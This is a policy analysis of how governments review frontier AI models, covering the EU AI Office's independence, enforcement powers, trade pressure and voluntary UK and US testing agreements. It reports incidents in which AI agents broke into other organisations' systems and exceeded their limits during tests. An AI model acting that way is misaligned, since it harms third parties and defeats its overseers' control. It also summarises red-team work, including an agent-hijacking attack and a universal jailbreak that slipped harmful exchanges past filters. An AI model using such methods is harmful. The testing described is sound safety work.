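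Rasser, who wants Congress to create an agency for such reviews, calls the present arrangement "the very definition of capture", because companies' untested claims determine what the government does. The arrangement doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's stricter standard for capture, since nobody has shown that Amazon or the other callers intended to turn policy to their own advantage. But the government had left itself no choice but to believe either Amazon or Anthropic.

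Testing before release did not prevent the episode. Both governments took part in testing Fable, but Amazon still found a jailbreak within two days of the launch. A review body would need the power and staff to keep testing after release, when far more people are trying to break a model.

Testers also could not decide how much risk is acceptable. An official who fears an attack within hours may reasonably want a model switched off before testing is finished. A good process would allow a short emergency suspension that lapsed unless the tests supported it. Even then, a commerce secretary could ignore a reassuring finding and send another "is informed" letter. Publishing the finding would make that more embarrassing, but only Congress or a court could prevent it.

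## The EU AI Office inside the European Commission

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to a frontier model, fine its developer and order the model off the market. Neither the British institute nor CAISI has any of these powers. The Commission's testers work in the European AI Office, which is a directorate of the Commission's civil service rather than a separate agency. The Commission also negotiates trade deals, funds European AI and proposes EU laws, so the testers belong to the same institution as politicians who may have reasons to treat a developer leniently.

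### An office with no legal identity of its own

The Commission created the Office before the EU had adopted its AI Act, the law the Office enforces. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) places the Office in DG CONNECT, the department for digital policy, and requires it to follow that department's annual management plan. The Office investigates possible breaches, evaluates models and assists "in the preparation of decisions of the Commission".

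Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models. The Commission must entrust this work to the AI Office, but remains free to organise itself as it chooses. Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* includes the definition that any reference in the Act to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission. So even where the law provides for the Office to adopt a decision, the decision is legally the Commission's.

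The Office is still a little more secure than its British and American counterparts, because the AI Act requires someone to enforce it and the Commission could not end that work simply by announcing it. But the Commission could merge the Office with another directorate, change its leaders or move its testers to other work.

Like the US Commerce Department, the Office promotes the industry it reviews. Its tasks under the founding decision include supporting the faster development and use of trustworthy AI and contributing to the EU's competitiveness. The European Commission's page about the Office lists a unit for excellence in AI and robotics alongside the units for AI safety and for regulation and compliance.

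### From a test result to a decision

Suppose a tester in the AI Safety unit finds that a model gives real help to someone making a nerve agent. A case team of technical staff and lawyers judges whether this is a breach of the Act or a "systemic risk", roughly a danger serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. If it is either, the team drafts preliminary findings to send to the developer.

Under the Commission's usual procedures, the draft goes from the head of unit to the Office's director and then to the director-general of DG CONNECT. The Commission's lawyers and other interested departments, which may include the trade department, comment on it. It also needs the support of Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president responsible for technology, and her political staff. An important decision then goes to the College, the 27 commissioners nominated by the member states. Fourteen votes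 are enough to adopt it, though the commissioners usually decide by consensus. They can delegate routine decisions to one commissioner.

Anyone from the head of unit upwards can delay the case without rejecting the finding. A senior official can ask for another round of tests, or the trade department can ask to wait for a better moment. The procedural rules limit how long the Commission has to impose a fine, but they set no deadline for acting on a test result.

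Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate models but does not require it to publish the results, and neither does the chapter on evaluations in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Anyone in the EU can request the Commission's documents, but the law on access has exceptions for investigations and commercial secrets.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, introduced a narrower duty in July 2026. The Office must publish its decisions on certain AI systems, the products built on models, when it accepts a company's commitments or finds a breach. Read literally, the duty also covers a decision to close a case without finding a breach. It would not cover a test result shelved before a case began.

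### Leadership, instructions and money

The head of the AI Office is a director in the Commission's civil service. The first, Lucilla Sioli, was already a director in DG CONNECT. The Commission appoints its directors and can move them to other posts. Under the EU's staff rules, it can also retire a senior official early "in the interests of the service". These rules protect officials from arbitrary dismissal but do not give the head of the Office a fixed term.

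The staff rules forbid officials to take instructions from anyone outside their institution, including national governments and AI companies. Inside the Commission, officials must follow their superiors' orders unless the orders are plainly illegal. An official who doubts an order can ask for it in writing.

The AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI Safety unit, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36. By either count, the unit is less than half the size of the British institute's technical staff, although it must enforce a law as well as test models.

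The AI Office's recruitment plans for 2027 depend on the budget. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 enforcement posts, all for contract staff. The first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six years. The Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment. A tester on a one-year contract needs a manager's goodwill to stay and may soon be seeking work at the companies under review.

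The omnibus requires that the Office receive "adequate resources", though this does not override the EU's budgetary procedure. Its preamble calls for a sufficient number of permanent staff, but neither provision sets a figure. The Office's operating money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for technology, and the Parliament and the member states approve the EU budget each year. In 2025 Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the Office's funding at €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million with which the British institute began. It also reported that at least two of the Office's staff had left for the institute that year.

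Outside estimates of the staff the Office needs are much higher. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued that the compliance and safety units alone should have at least 200 people. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### The scientific panel

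The Act also creates a panel of outside scientists, who can issue alerts without a commissioner's permission. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* allows up to 60 members, chosen through an open call for two-year terms that the Commission can renew. If qualified candidates apply, the panel should include one to three nationals of each EU country and of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries.

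Panel members may not work for an AI provider during their term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their interests, including relevant ones of close family, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. Article 68 of the Act also forbids members to take instructions from anyone, including the Commission. On paper, this gives the panel a protection that the Office's own testers lack.

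The panel's strongest tool is the "qualified alert" under Article 90. The panel can send one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on models with systemic risk. Members can start work on an alert on their own initiative. A majority of the whole panel must vote to send it, which means 31 members if all 60 seats are filled. The alert must name a contact at the developer and set out the facts and the reasons for suspicion.

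An alert allows the Commission to use its powers of investigation but does not oblige it to. A senior official who wanted to ignore an inconvenient test by the Office's staff would find it harder to ignore 31 scientists from across Europe, any of whom might resign in protest. But the Commission has several ways to influence the panel without giving instructions:

- It appoints the members, decides whether to renew their terms and can dismiss those who no longer meet the conditions. It also appoints the chair, on the panel's recommendation.
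- The AI Office helps to run the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure.
- The panel cannot demand information from a developer directly. A third of its members must support a request, and the Office can turn it down.
- Members receive pay only for tasks that the Office has requested, so an alert on their own initiative is unpaid work.

The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where this would reveal trade secrets or the EU's "strategic interests". The rule does not mention alerts, so it is unclear whether the public would learn of an alert the Commission decided not to pursue. "Strategic interests" is broad enough to cover a trade negotiation.

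### What the Commission can order

Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a developer to comply with the Act, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also tell the developer to restrict the model's availability, or to withdraw or recall it. These measures are "requests" under the Act, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

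Before requesting a measure, the Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often promise to change their behaviour to avoid a formal finding against them. Such a deal can make a model safer within weeks, and can also let both sides avoid a public argument about what the testers found.

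Developers have considerable procedural rights. The Commission must state the exact grounds for any measure and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond beforehand. If it is considering a fine, it must send preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply and give access to its file. Developers can also object to an outside expert the Commission has appointed to test their model. In its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, still wanted "significant improvements" to the draft of these rules.

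If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening a formal case, on the basis of an apparent breach of the Act. But it must adopt a decision that a court can examine. Under this procedure, the Commission would have had to explain in writing what was wrong with the two Anthropic models that the US government suspended in June.

A developer can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's General Court, then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. The judges can annul an order, and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. This makes it risky for the Commission to exaggerate a finding for political reasons.

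Court review does much less to stop the Commission from suppressing a finding. A developer that receives no order has no reason to sue. A researcher who thinks the Commission should have acted would struggle to get a court to hear the case, because EU law lets private parties challenge inaction only when the missing decision would have been addressed to them or concerned them directly. The Act lets companies that build products on another company's model file complaints, and the Commission must hear those companies before closing cases that began with their complaints.

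The omnibus adds another modest check on inaction by the Office. It gives the Office exclusive supervision of most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. A national authority that suspects a breach involving such a system can ask the Office to act, and within four months the Office must either announce that it will use its powers or explain why it won't.

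### The first four months of enforcement

The omnibus delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, until December 2027 or August 2028. It did not change the start date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirmed as 2 August 2026. Models that reached the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Nearly all frontier models are newer than that, so the exception hardly affects them.

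Enforcement began just after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The Commission was already talking to both companies by 31 July, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

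The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Virkkunen confirmed them but did not name the recipients, and said some developers had received none because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). It is sensible not to request information the Commission already has, but a formal request leaves a clearer record than a conversation. Outsiders also cannot tell which companies the Commission dealt with informally.

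On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Commission can use its powers before opening proceedings, so an investigation need not mean a formal case. No model developer appears to have received an order or fine by early December.

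Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents at all (Constantin 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*). The Act applies to companies that place models on the EU market, and Article 2 exempts research and testing before a model reaches that market. But Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its use. Under the narrower reading, the main rules would not cover a dangerous model as long as its developer kept it in the laboratory. A court may have to decide, and the Commission could use the uncertainty as a respectable reason not to act.

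### Stricter rules for national authorities

National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on AI systems, from medical devices to recruitment software. Article 70 requires them to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". The Commission enforces the rules on the most powerful models, but it has no equivalent duty to keep its AI Office independent of its politicians.

| | National authorities | Scientific panel | AI Office |
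|---|---|---|---|
| Independence under the Act | Must act independently and impartially | Members may take no instructions | No separate guarantee |
| Who chooses the people | Each member state, under its own law | Commission, after an open call | Commission |
| Resources | Member state must provide adequate staff and money | Pay for tasks the Office requests | "Adequate", subject to the EU budget |

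EU data protection law goes much further in guaranteeing independence. A directive required supervisory authorities to act with "complete independence". In *Commission v Germany* (case C-518/07), decided in March 2010, the Court of Justice considered the powers of German state governments to scrutinise and overrule the authorities that supervised private companies' use of personal data. Germany argued that the directive required independence only from the companies being supervised, and that government scrutiny merely kept the authorities within the law and answerable to voters.

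The Court rejected this, holding that complete independence rules out any direct or indirect outside influence, including from the state. A government might want to protect a company important to the local economy, or to have the data for itself. The risk of political influence was enough, without proof that any minister had interfered, because an authority might adjust its decisions in advance to suit its overseers.

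The judges also answered the objection that such independence is undemocratic: parliaments and governments could still appoint an authority's leaders, legislators could define its powers, and the authority could report to parliament. In a 2012 case against Austria, the Court went further and objected to a data protection authority whose members were legally free from instructions but whose office was part of the Federal Chancellery and staffed by Chancellery officials.

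The AI Office would easily fail this test because its staff are Commission officials, the Office's superiors can instruct them, and the Commission has an economic interest in European AI companies. But the rulings do not make this arrangement unlawful, because they interpret a phrase in data protection law that the AI Act does not use, even for national authorities. Spain, for example, has attached its AI supervision agency to a ministry.

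The Commission can also answer that the EU treaties require it to be "completely independent" and forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. A German state minister had no such duty. The Office therefore has considerable legal protection from pressure by the German, French and US governments, but none from the Commission's other priorities. Although the Commission brought both data protection cases, it has not applied the same reasoning to its own enforcement of the AI Act.

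### Trade pressure on enforcement

The clearest evidence that these priorities can affect a case comes from competition law. The Commission had planned to fine Google on 1 September 2025 for favouring its own services in online advertising. Press reports said Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, objected while the EU was waiting for the United States to cut tariffs on European cars. The Commission announced the €2.95 billion fine on 5 September.

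The delay lasted only four days, and President Trump responded to the fine by threatening trade retaliation. A commissioner with no responsibility for competition could apparently stop a finished decision at the last moment, but the Commission was still willing to punish a large American company when it expected retaliation. A four-day delay made little difference to a case that had taken years, but it could matter a great deal if the decision concerned a dangerous model due for release that week.

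American pressure has continued. In December 2025 the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner, from entering the country because of his role in European rules for online platforms. Breton had also signed the decision that created the AI Office. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission fined Google again and Trump threatened tariffs. Fortune (2026) put that month's fines on large technology companies at billions of euros in a single week.

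There is less evidence that US pressure affected the AI Act. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU objected to a draft code of practice for model developers, and the Commission published the final code that July. In November the Financial Times reported that plans to weaken the Act were a response to pressure from technology companies and the Trump administration. The omnibus postponed many of the Act's rules. The official reason was that technical standards were late, which was true. The omnibus did not postpone the rules on frontier models, which matter most to American developers.

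Nobody has shown that trade officials have delayed or softened a finding by the AI Office. But American companies develop most frontier models, and CAISI's mandate includes protecting them from burdensome foreign rules. The Commission could hardly recall one of their models without risking a trade dispute, and Trade Commissioner Šefčovič or a successor would take part in the discussion.

### The Commission's record in competition cases

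Defenders of the arrangement can point to the Commission's record of enforcing competition law since the 1960s. In 2001 it blocked the merger of the American companies General Electric and Honeywell after US authorities had approved it. In 2019 it stopped Siemens and Alstom from combining their train businesses, although the German and French governments wanted the merger. In Gilardi and Maggetti's terms, the Commission has shown actual independence in this work despite having little formal independence.

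The courts have also kept the Commission careful. In 2022 the General Court annulled fines of roughly €1 billion each on Intel and Qualcomm because of faults in the Commission's analysis or procedure. Officials who expect judges to check their evidence have a strong reason to get the facts right and to resist a politician who wants a harsher finding than the evidence supports.

The Commission's record in competition cases is less reassuring about whether it would delay decisions on AI models. Commissioners could not simply postpone an awkward merger decision, because the merger cases had legal deadlines and a merger generally goes ahead if the Commission misses them. The Google case had no such deadline, and neither does an investigation of an AI model. The competition department also had decades of experience and a larger staff when it challenged powerful companies, while the AI Office has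 to build its reputation with a few dozen testers.

### A separate agency

In its 2023 version of the AI Act, the European Parliament proposed an AI Office that would be an independent EU body with its own legal personality and would mainly coordinate national authorities. According to *European Commission prepares to launch Office for AI* (2024), a blog post relaying reporting by the news site Euractiv, negotiators scaled this back to an office within the Commission with a separate budget line. The idea of an independent body goes back to competition policy in the 1990s, when Germany argued for an independent European cartel office but failed to persuade enough other governments.

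EU law limits the powers an AI agency could hold. Since its 1958 *Meroni* ruling, the Court of Justice has not allowed EU institutions to delegate broad policy choices to outside bodies. It relaxed this rule in 2014, when it accepted that the European Securities and Markets Authority could ban certain trades under precise conditions. That agency also supervises credit rating firms directly and can fine them, and its board may not take instructions from the Commission. An AI agency with similar powers therefore looks legally possible, but the Court might strike down an unrestricted power to recall any model the agency thought too risky.

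Findings raise much less legal difficulty than recalls. The EU already separates the two for new medicines. Scientists at the European Medicines Agency assess a drug and give an opinion, and the Commission decides whether to authorise it. The Commission must give detailed reasons if it departs from the opinion. The agency publishes its assessment with commercial secrets removed. Under the same arrangement for AI, commissioners could still leave a model on the market because of a trade dispute, but the test results would already be public.

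## Voluntary agreements that give reviewers access to models

The British institute and CAISI rely for access to frontier models on agreements that a developer may decline or abandon, whereas the European Commission can demand access. The UK government has published DSIT's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in full. Only official summaries of the American agreements are public, and *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an account of the latest ones, noted that the administration had not disclosed the details.

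### What the agreements contain

CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as memoranda of understanding with no legal force. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. In Britain, DSIT signed agreements in 2025 with Anthropic (February), OpenAI (July) and Google DeepMind (December).

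The British memorandum with Google DeepMind is more definite about access than the one with OpenAI. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company gives the AI Security Institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) lists things the partnership "may include", such as a new programme for sharing technical information. NIST describes the American terms in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* and *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

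| Agreement | Access to models | Duration | Publication of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| US with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | "Major new models", before and after release | Not in the summary | Not in the summary |
| UK with OpenAI, July 2025 | No specific promise | No fixed term | No provision |
| UK with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" to frontier models | 36 months | No provision |
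| US with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Tests before and after release | Not in the summary | Not in the summary |

None of these documents specifies how long before a launch testers receive a model, whereas the separate offer in Executive Order 14409 mentions a period of up to 30 days. The documents also do not define "major" or "priority", so a developer could call an update minor, or a launch experimental, and still claim to have kept its commitments.

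Testers need access to a model both with and without its safeguards, because the public version's refusals can hide what the model could do for someone who got past them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving the US and UK governments a range of versions, from unprotected to fully protected, along with the design of the safeguards and a record of their known weaknesses.

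These terms do not specify who sees a finding first, but in practice the developer learns of it early. The 2024 summary described plans to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, in collaboration with the British institute. After AI agents exceeded their limits in the British tests of late July 2026, the institute told the company on 3 August, according to OpenAI. Telling the developer first is normal in computer security, but it gives the company time to prepare its own version of events before outsiders know there is a finding.

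### The bargain over weights and logs

Britain's arrangements began in 2023, when Rishi Sunak obtained a promise of "early or priority access" from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. His officials then had to work out what that meant. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), they asked for the models' weights, which would have allowed a deeper inspection than exchanging text with a model. The companies refused to share the weights, their most valuable property, partly because other governments would then want them too. The officials dropped the request once it became clear that a chat interface was enough for the tests they had planned.

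The tests ran on the companies' own computers, where employees might watch. Some researchers worried that a company that saw the questions could train its model to hide unsafe behaviour. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the institute's tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type in classified information. For example, they could ask about a harmless virus that required the same laboratory skills as a dangerous one.

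CAISI's 2026 agreements go further on secrecy by supporting testing in classified environments. Staff from other US agencies can take part, and they regularly give feedback through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce. A finding may therefore reach officials outside the Commerce Department even if the public never sees it.

### The vanished announcement

In its May 2026 release, which gave the count of more than 40 evaluations, NIST also disclosed that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. Outsiders cannot tell what changed because they have seen neither the old terms nor the new ones.

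The Commerce Department removed its own announcement from its website within a week. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, found on 11 May that the link led to an error message and later to CAISI's site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately answered Reuters' questions. The deletion concealed little, because NIST's release is available online. There is no sign that the agreements ended.

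The 2024 agreements had more serious gaps from the start. The Congressional Research Service points out that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier company. The 2026 additions brought the number of companies to five. Meta is not one of them, although the AI Security Institute lists it among the companies that agreed at the Bletchley summit to collaborate on safety evaluations.

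### Google DeepMind as partner and supplier

Britain's December 2025 memorandum with Google DeepMind covers much more than testing. Google DeepMind and Google Cloud would explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for government departments, and Google DeepMind would try to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. British scientists would get priority access to Google DeepMind's research tools. The memorandum states that taking part will not affect Google's chances of winning government contracts. This protects rival bidders, but not a tester whose report might embarrass a company that ministers want to work with.

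Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also have a separate research memorandum, announced the same day. It includes joint publications and shared access to models, data and ideas, according to Google DeepMind's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). The research topics include the effects of AI on the economy and ways to monitor a model's written reasoning. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* presents the agreement as a step beyond two years of testing the company's models.

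The research could well improve the tests, since a method for reading a model's reasoning is easier to develop with the people who built the model. It also means some institute staff will write papers with employees of a company whose products their colleagues assess. Neither announcement explains how the institute will keep the research separate from the assessments.

### Tests that led to repairs

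On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the US and UK governments. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent, which can use a computer and websites on a person's behalf. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws and at first thought that attackers could not exploit them. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

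OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had received early access to study how the product worked, but it attacked the released version, so the public was probably already using the product while it was vulnerable. The case is better evidence that developers fix flaws quickly than that reviewers catch them before launch.

The British institute's work with OpenAI lasted longer. From May 2025 it attacked the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people make biological weapons. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI fixed some product faults, changed how it enforced its rules and retrained some of its filters, and the institute then attacked the safeguards again. According to OpenAI, the institute thought the full system had become substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated methods and set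 off so many warnings that the company would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried.

Anthropic made a larger change after testers from the two governments found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so the company's filters missed them. It restructured its safeguards to address that whole class of weakness instead of blocking the one example.

The companies wrote these accounts and chose what to include. Neither account describes a finding that delayed a launch or lists the weaknesses that remained. Still, the accounts describe specific repairs, and CAISI and the institute could have contradicted a false description of their work.

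Early access also enabled the British institute to warn the public about Mythos in April 2026, while Anthropic was still withholding the model from general release. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated cyberattack in full. Narayan, the AI minister, announced the result while the Bank of England and the Treasury were preparing to discuss the danger to banks.

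### Gemini 2.5 Pro

By January 2025 the British institute had tested 16 models. TIME could name three that the institute had tested before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. There may have been others, but more than a year after the institute opened, there were few confirmed cases of the early access promised in 2023.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. When Fortune (2025) asked whether the British or American institute had examined the model, Google's statement did not answer the question. Google published a brief report 22 days after the launch. A fuller report on 28 April mentioned outside testers without naming them.

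In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge it made at a 2024 international summit. Companies that signed the pledge promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks, and to disclose whether outsiders such as government institutes had taken part in testing. The parliamentarians called Google's delay in reporting "a troubling breach of trust", according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name each model's outside testers and the dates of their tests.

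Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. It said its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". But it also told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release. Someone who read only the first statement could easily have assumed that the institute tested the model before release.

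The parliamentarians' strongest complaint was about disclosure. Google had promised to explain who was involved in testing, but it confirmed the institute's part only after five months and a public complaint. The pledge, as the press described it, did not clearly oblige Google to give the institute access before release. Google had also defended the missing report by calling the launch "experimental", although it had already made the model available to all its free users.

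Less than four months after the letter, DSIT signed the memorandum with Google DeepMind. DSIT accepted "priority technical access" without explaining the phrase, though it could have required access before release or adopted the letter's definition of deployment.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House

Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute in September 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times' claim that this was the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Google's account of Gemini 2.5 Pro casts doubt on that claim, unless the institute had never asked for Gemini in advance. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and other companies.

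Anthropic gave no reason for the refusal. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that the institute had reported the previous model's unauthorised actions only weeks before, so the refusal could look like a punishment. There may be a more innocent explanation. After the July incident, Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its controls on them, which was a sensible precaution before giving anyone access to a new model. Anthropic may also have been limiting Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations, though the institute had access to Mythos 5 despite a similar limit.

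Later that month, the White House wanted the US government to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before British officials tested them, "because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Whether the White House had any part in the earlier refusal is unknown.

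The White House had reversed its position by 11 October, according to press reports cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). On 12 October, Narayan said the institute would keep its access to models before release, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

The British institute therefore needs goodwill from the developer and, at times, from the developer's government. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes British fears that the US government would become the only reviewer of frontier models. Those fears were reasonable, and they should concern Americans too. CAISI has published no assessment of an American model since June, so shutting out the British testers would remove one of the few government sources of public findings about such models.

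### How dependence could weaken a finding

There is good evidence that testers feel they need to stay on good terms with developers. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, told TIME that "we want to preserve our relationships with labs", and that this was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime". After the argument over weights, officials strongly preferred keeping the companies cooperative to risking losing access to the models. TIME also reports that the institute, citing security and intellectual property, often did not publish its results or say whether a company had acted on them.

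This dependence plausibly softens what testers write, though that is an inference. Suppose a tester finds a serious weakness and believes that a blunt public report would raise the chance of losing access to the developer's next model from 5 per cent to 25 per cent. Publishing it is then worthwhile only if it would do more than a fifth as much good as testing the next model. If the next model is likely to be more dangerous, a conscientious tester might choose milder wording for the public's sake, even if the developer has made no threat.

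Outsiders would struggle to notice a biased review. Falsifying a score is risky because colleagues and the developer can repeat the test, but testers have more freedom to choose which tests to run, what to put in the summary and whether to publish before the launch. For example, a report could truthfully emphasise either that a safeguard had improved or that testers could still defeat it.

Nobody has publicly identified a finding that CAISI or the British institute softened or withheld to keep its access, and both have published unfavourable findings. Joint tests of a version of Anthropic's Claude in 2024 found that its safeguards could be "routinely circumvented". The British institute also named both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models when it described the July 2026 incident. If Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that description, the institute lost access to the model for being candid.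 Even if the two events were unrelated, testers elsewhere may suspect a link because one followed the other.

Developers also depend on the testers, which limits the danger. The testers offer expertise in weapons and intelligence that developers could not easily hire, and a government's favourable opinion is valuable, as Anthropic found when it cited CAISI during the June suspension. But a developer loses little by refusing access if nobody hears about it. Journalists, not the institute, made the cases of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mythos 5.1 public. The institute could discourage refusals by publishing a list of the models it had asked to test and the date it received each one.

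Consent also affects which models get tested. A company has more reason to volunteer if it expects a good result, so the completed tests may make the industry look safer than it is. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had not yet published a safety report for it when TIME wrote about the parliamentarians' letter that August. xAI reached its agreement with CAISI in May 2026.

### What willing developers provide

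Cooperation can give testers access and help that a legal power might not. For the work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the British institute unreleased prototypes and let it read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations for misuse. OpenAI also turned off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts, and its engineers built special versions of the safeguards in response to what the testers found. The engineers and testers met about once a week. A regulator could compel a company to hand over a model and its documents, but would find it harder to compel the company's engineers to work creatively with testers.

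The arrangement also lets testers start before a design is final. Anthropic gave both governments early prototypes of its filters and was in daily contact with them during critical phases. If the governments had made a formal demand instead, lawyers would have had time to object, and the same material might have arrived only after the launch.

Working closely with a company helps testers attack a model's safeguards, because they benefit from knowing as much as possible about the design. It is riskier when they are measuring the model's dangerous abilities, because the test questions have to stay secret and testers who meet company engineers every week have to be careful about what they reveal.

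Even with generous access, the testers have not been able to declare a model safe. Irving said in early 2025 that the science was not strong enough to rule out every risk, and that some experiments could be done only inside the companies. At that time the institute also lacked the equipment and specialists to examine a model's weights, so a right to obtain them would not have helped immediately.

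In most of the documented successes, developers fixed flaws that testers had found. Testers and developers largely share an interest in such fixes, since neither wants an attacker to find the flaw first. Their interests diverge when a finding would delay a profitable launch or embarrass the company publicly. OpenAI and Anthropic have fixed many of the faults government testers reported, but neither has publicly described postponing a release because of what CAISI or the British institute found.

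## Legal powers to demand information from developers

Voluntary access works best when the developer and the reviewer want the same thing. In case they don't, a legislature can give the reviewer a legal power to demand documents, data or the model itself, with a penalty for refusal. The European Commission has been able to enforce such a power over frontier models since August 2026. The US government had a narrower one from 2023 until President Trump withdrew it in January 2025. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to disclose certain information without being asked.

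### How a demand works

Tax inspectors, competition authorities and bank supervisors have had powers to demand information from companies for decades, and most of these powers work in a similar way. A statute sets the trigger, which may be suspicion of a breach or only a need to check compliance. Officials then send a written demand that gives its legal basis and purpose, lists the material they want and sets a deadline. The authority can fine a company that sends nothing or sends false information. The company can ask a court to cancel the demand or the fine.

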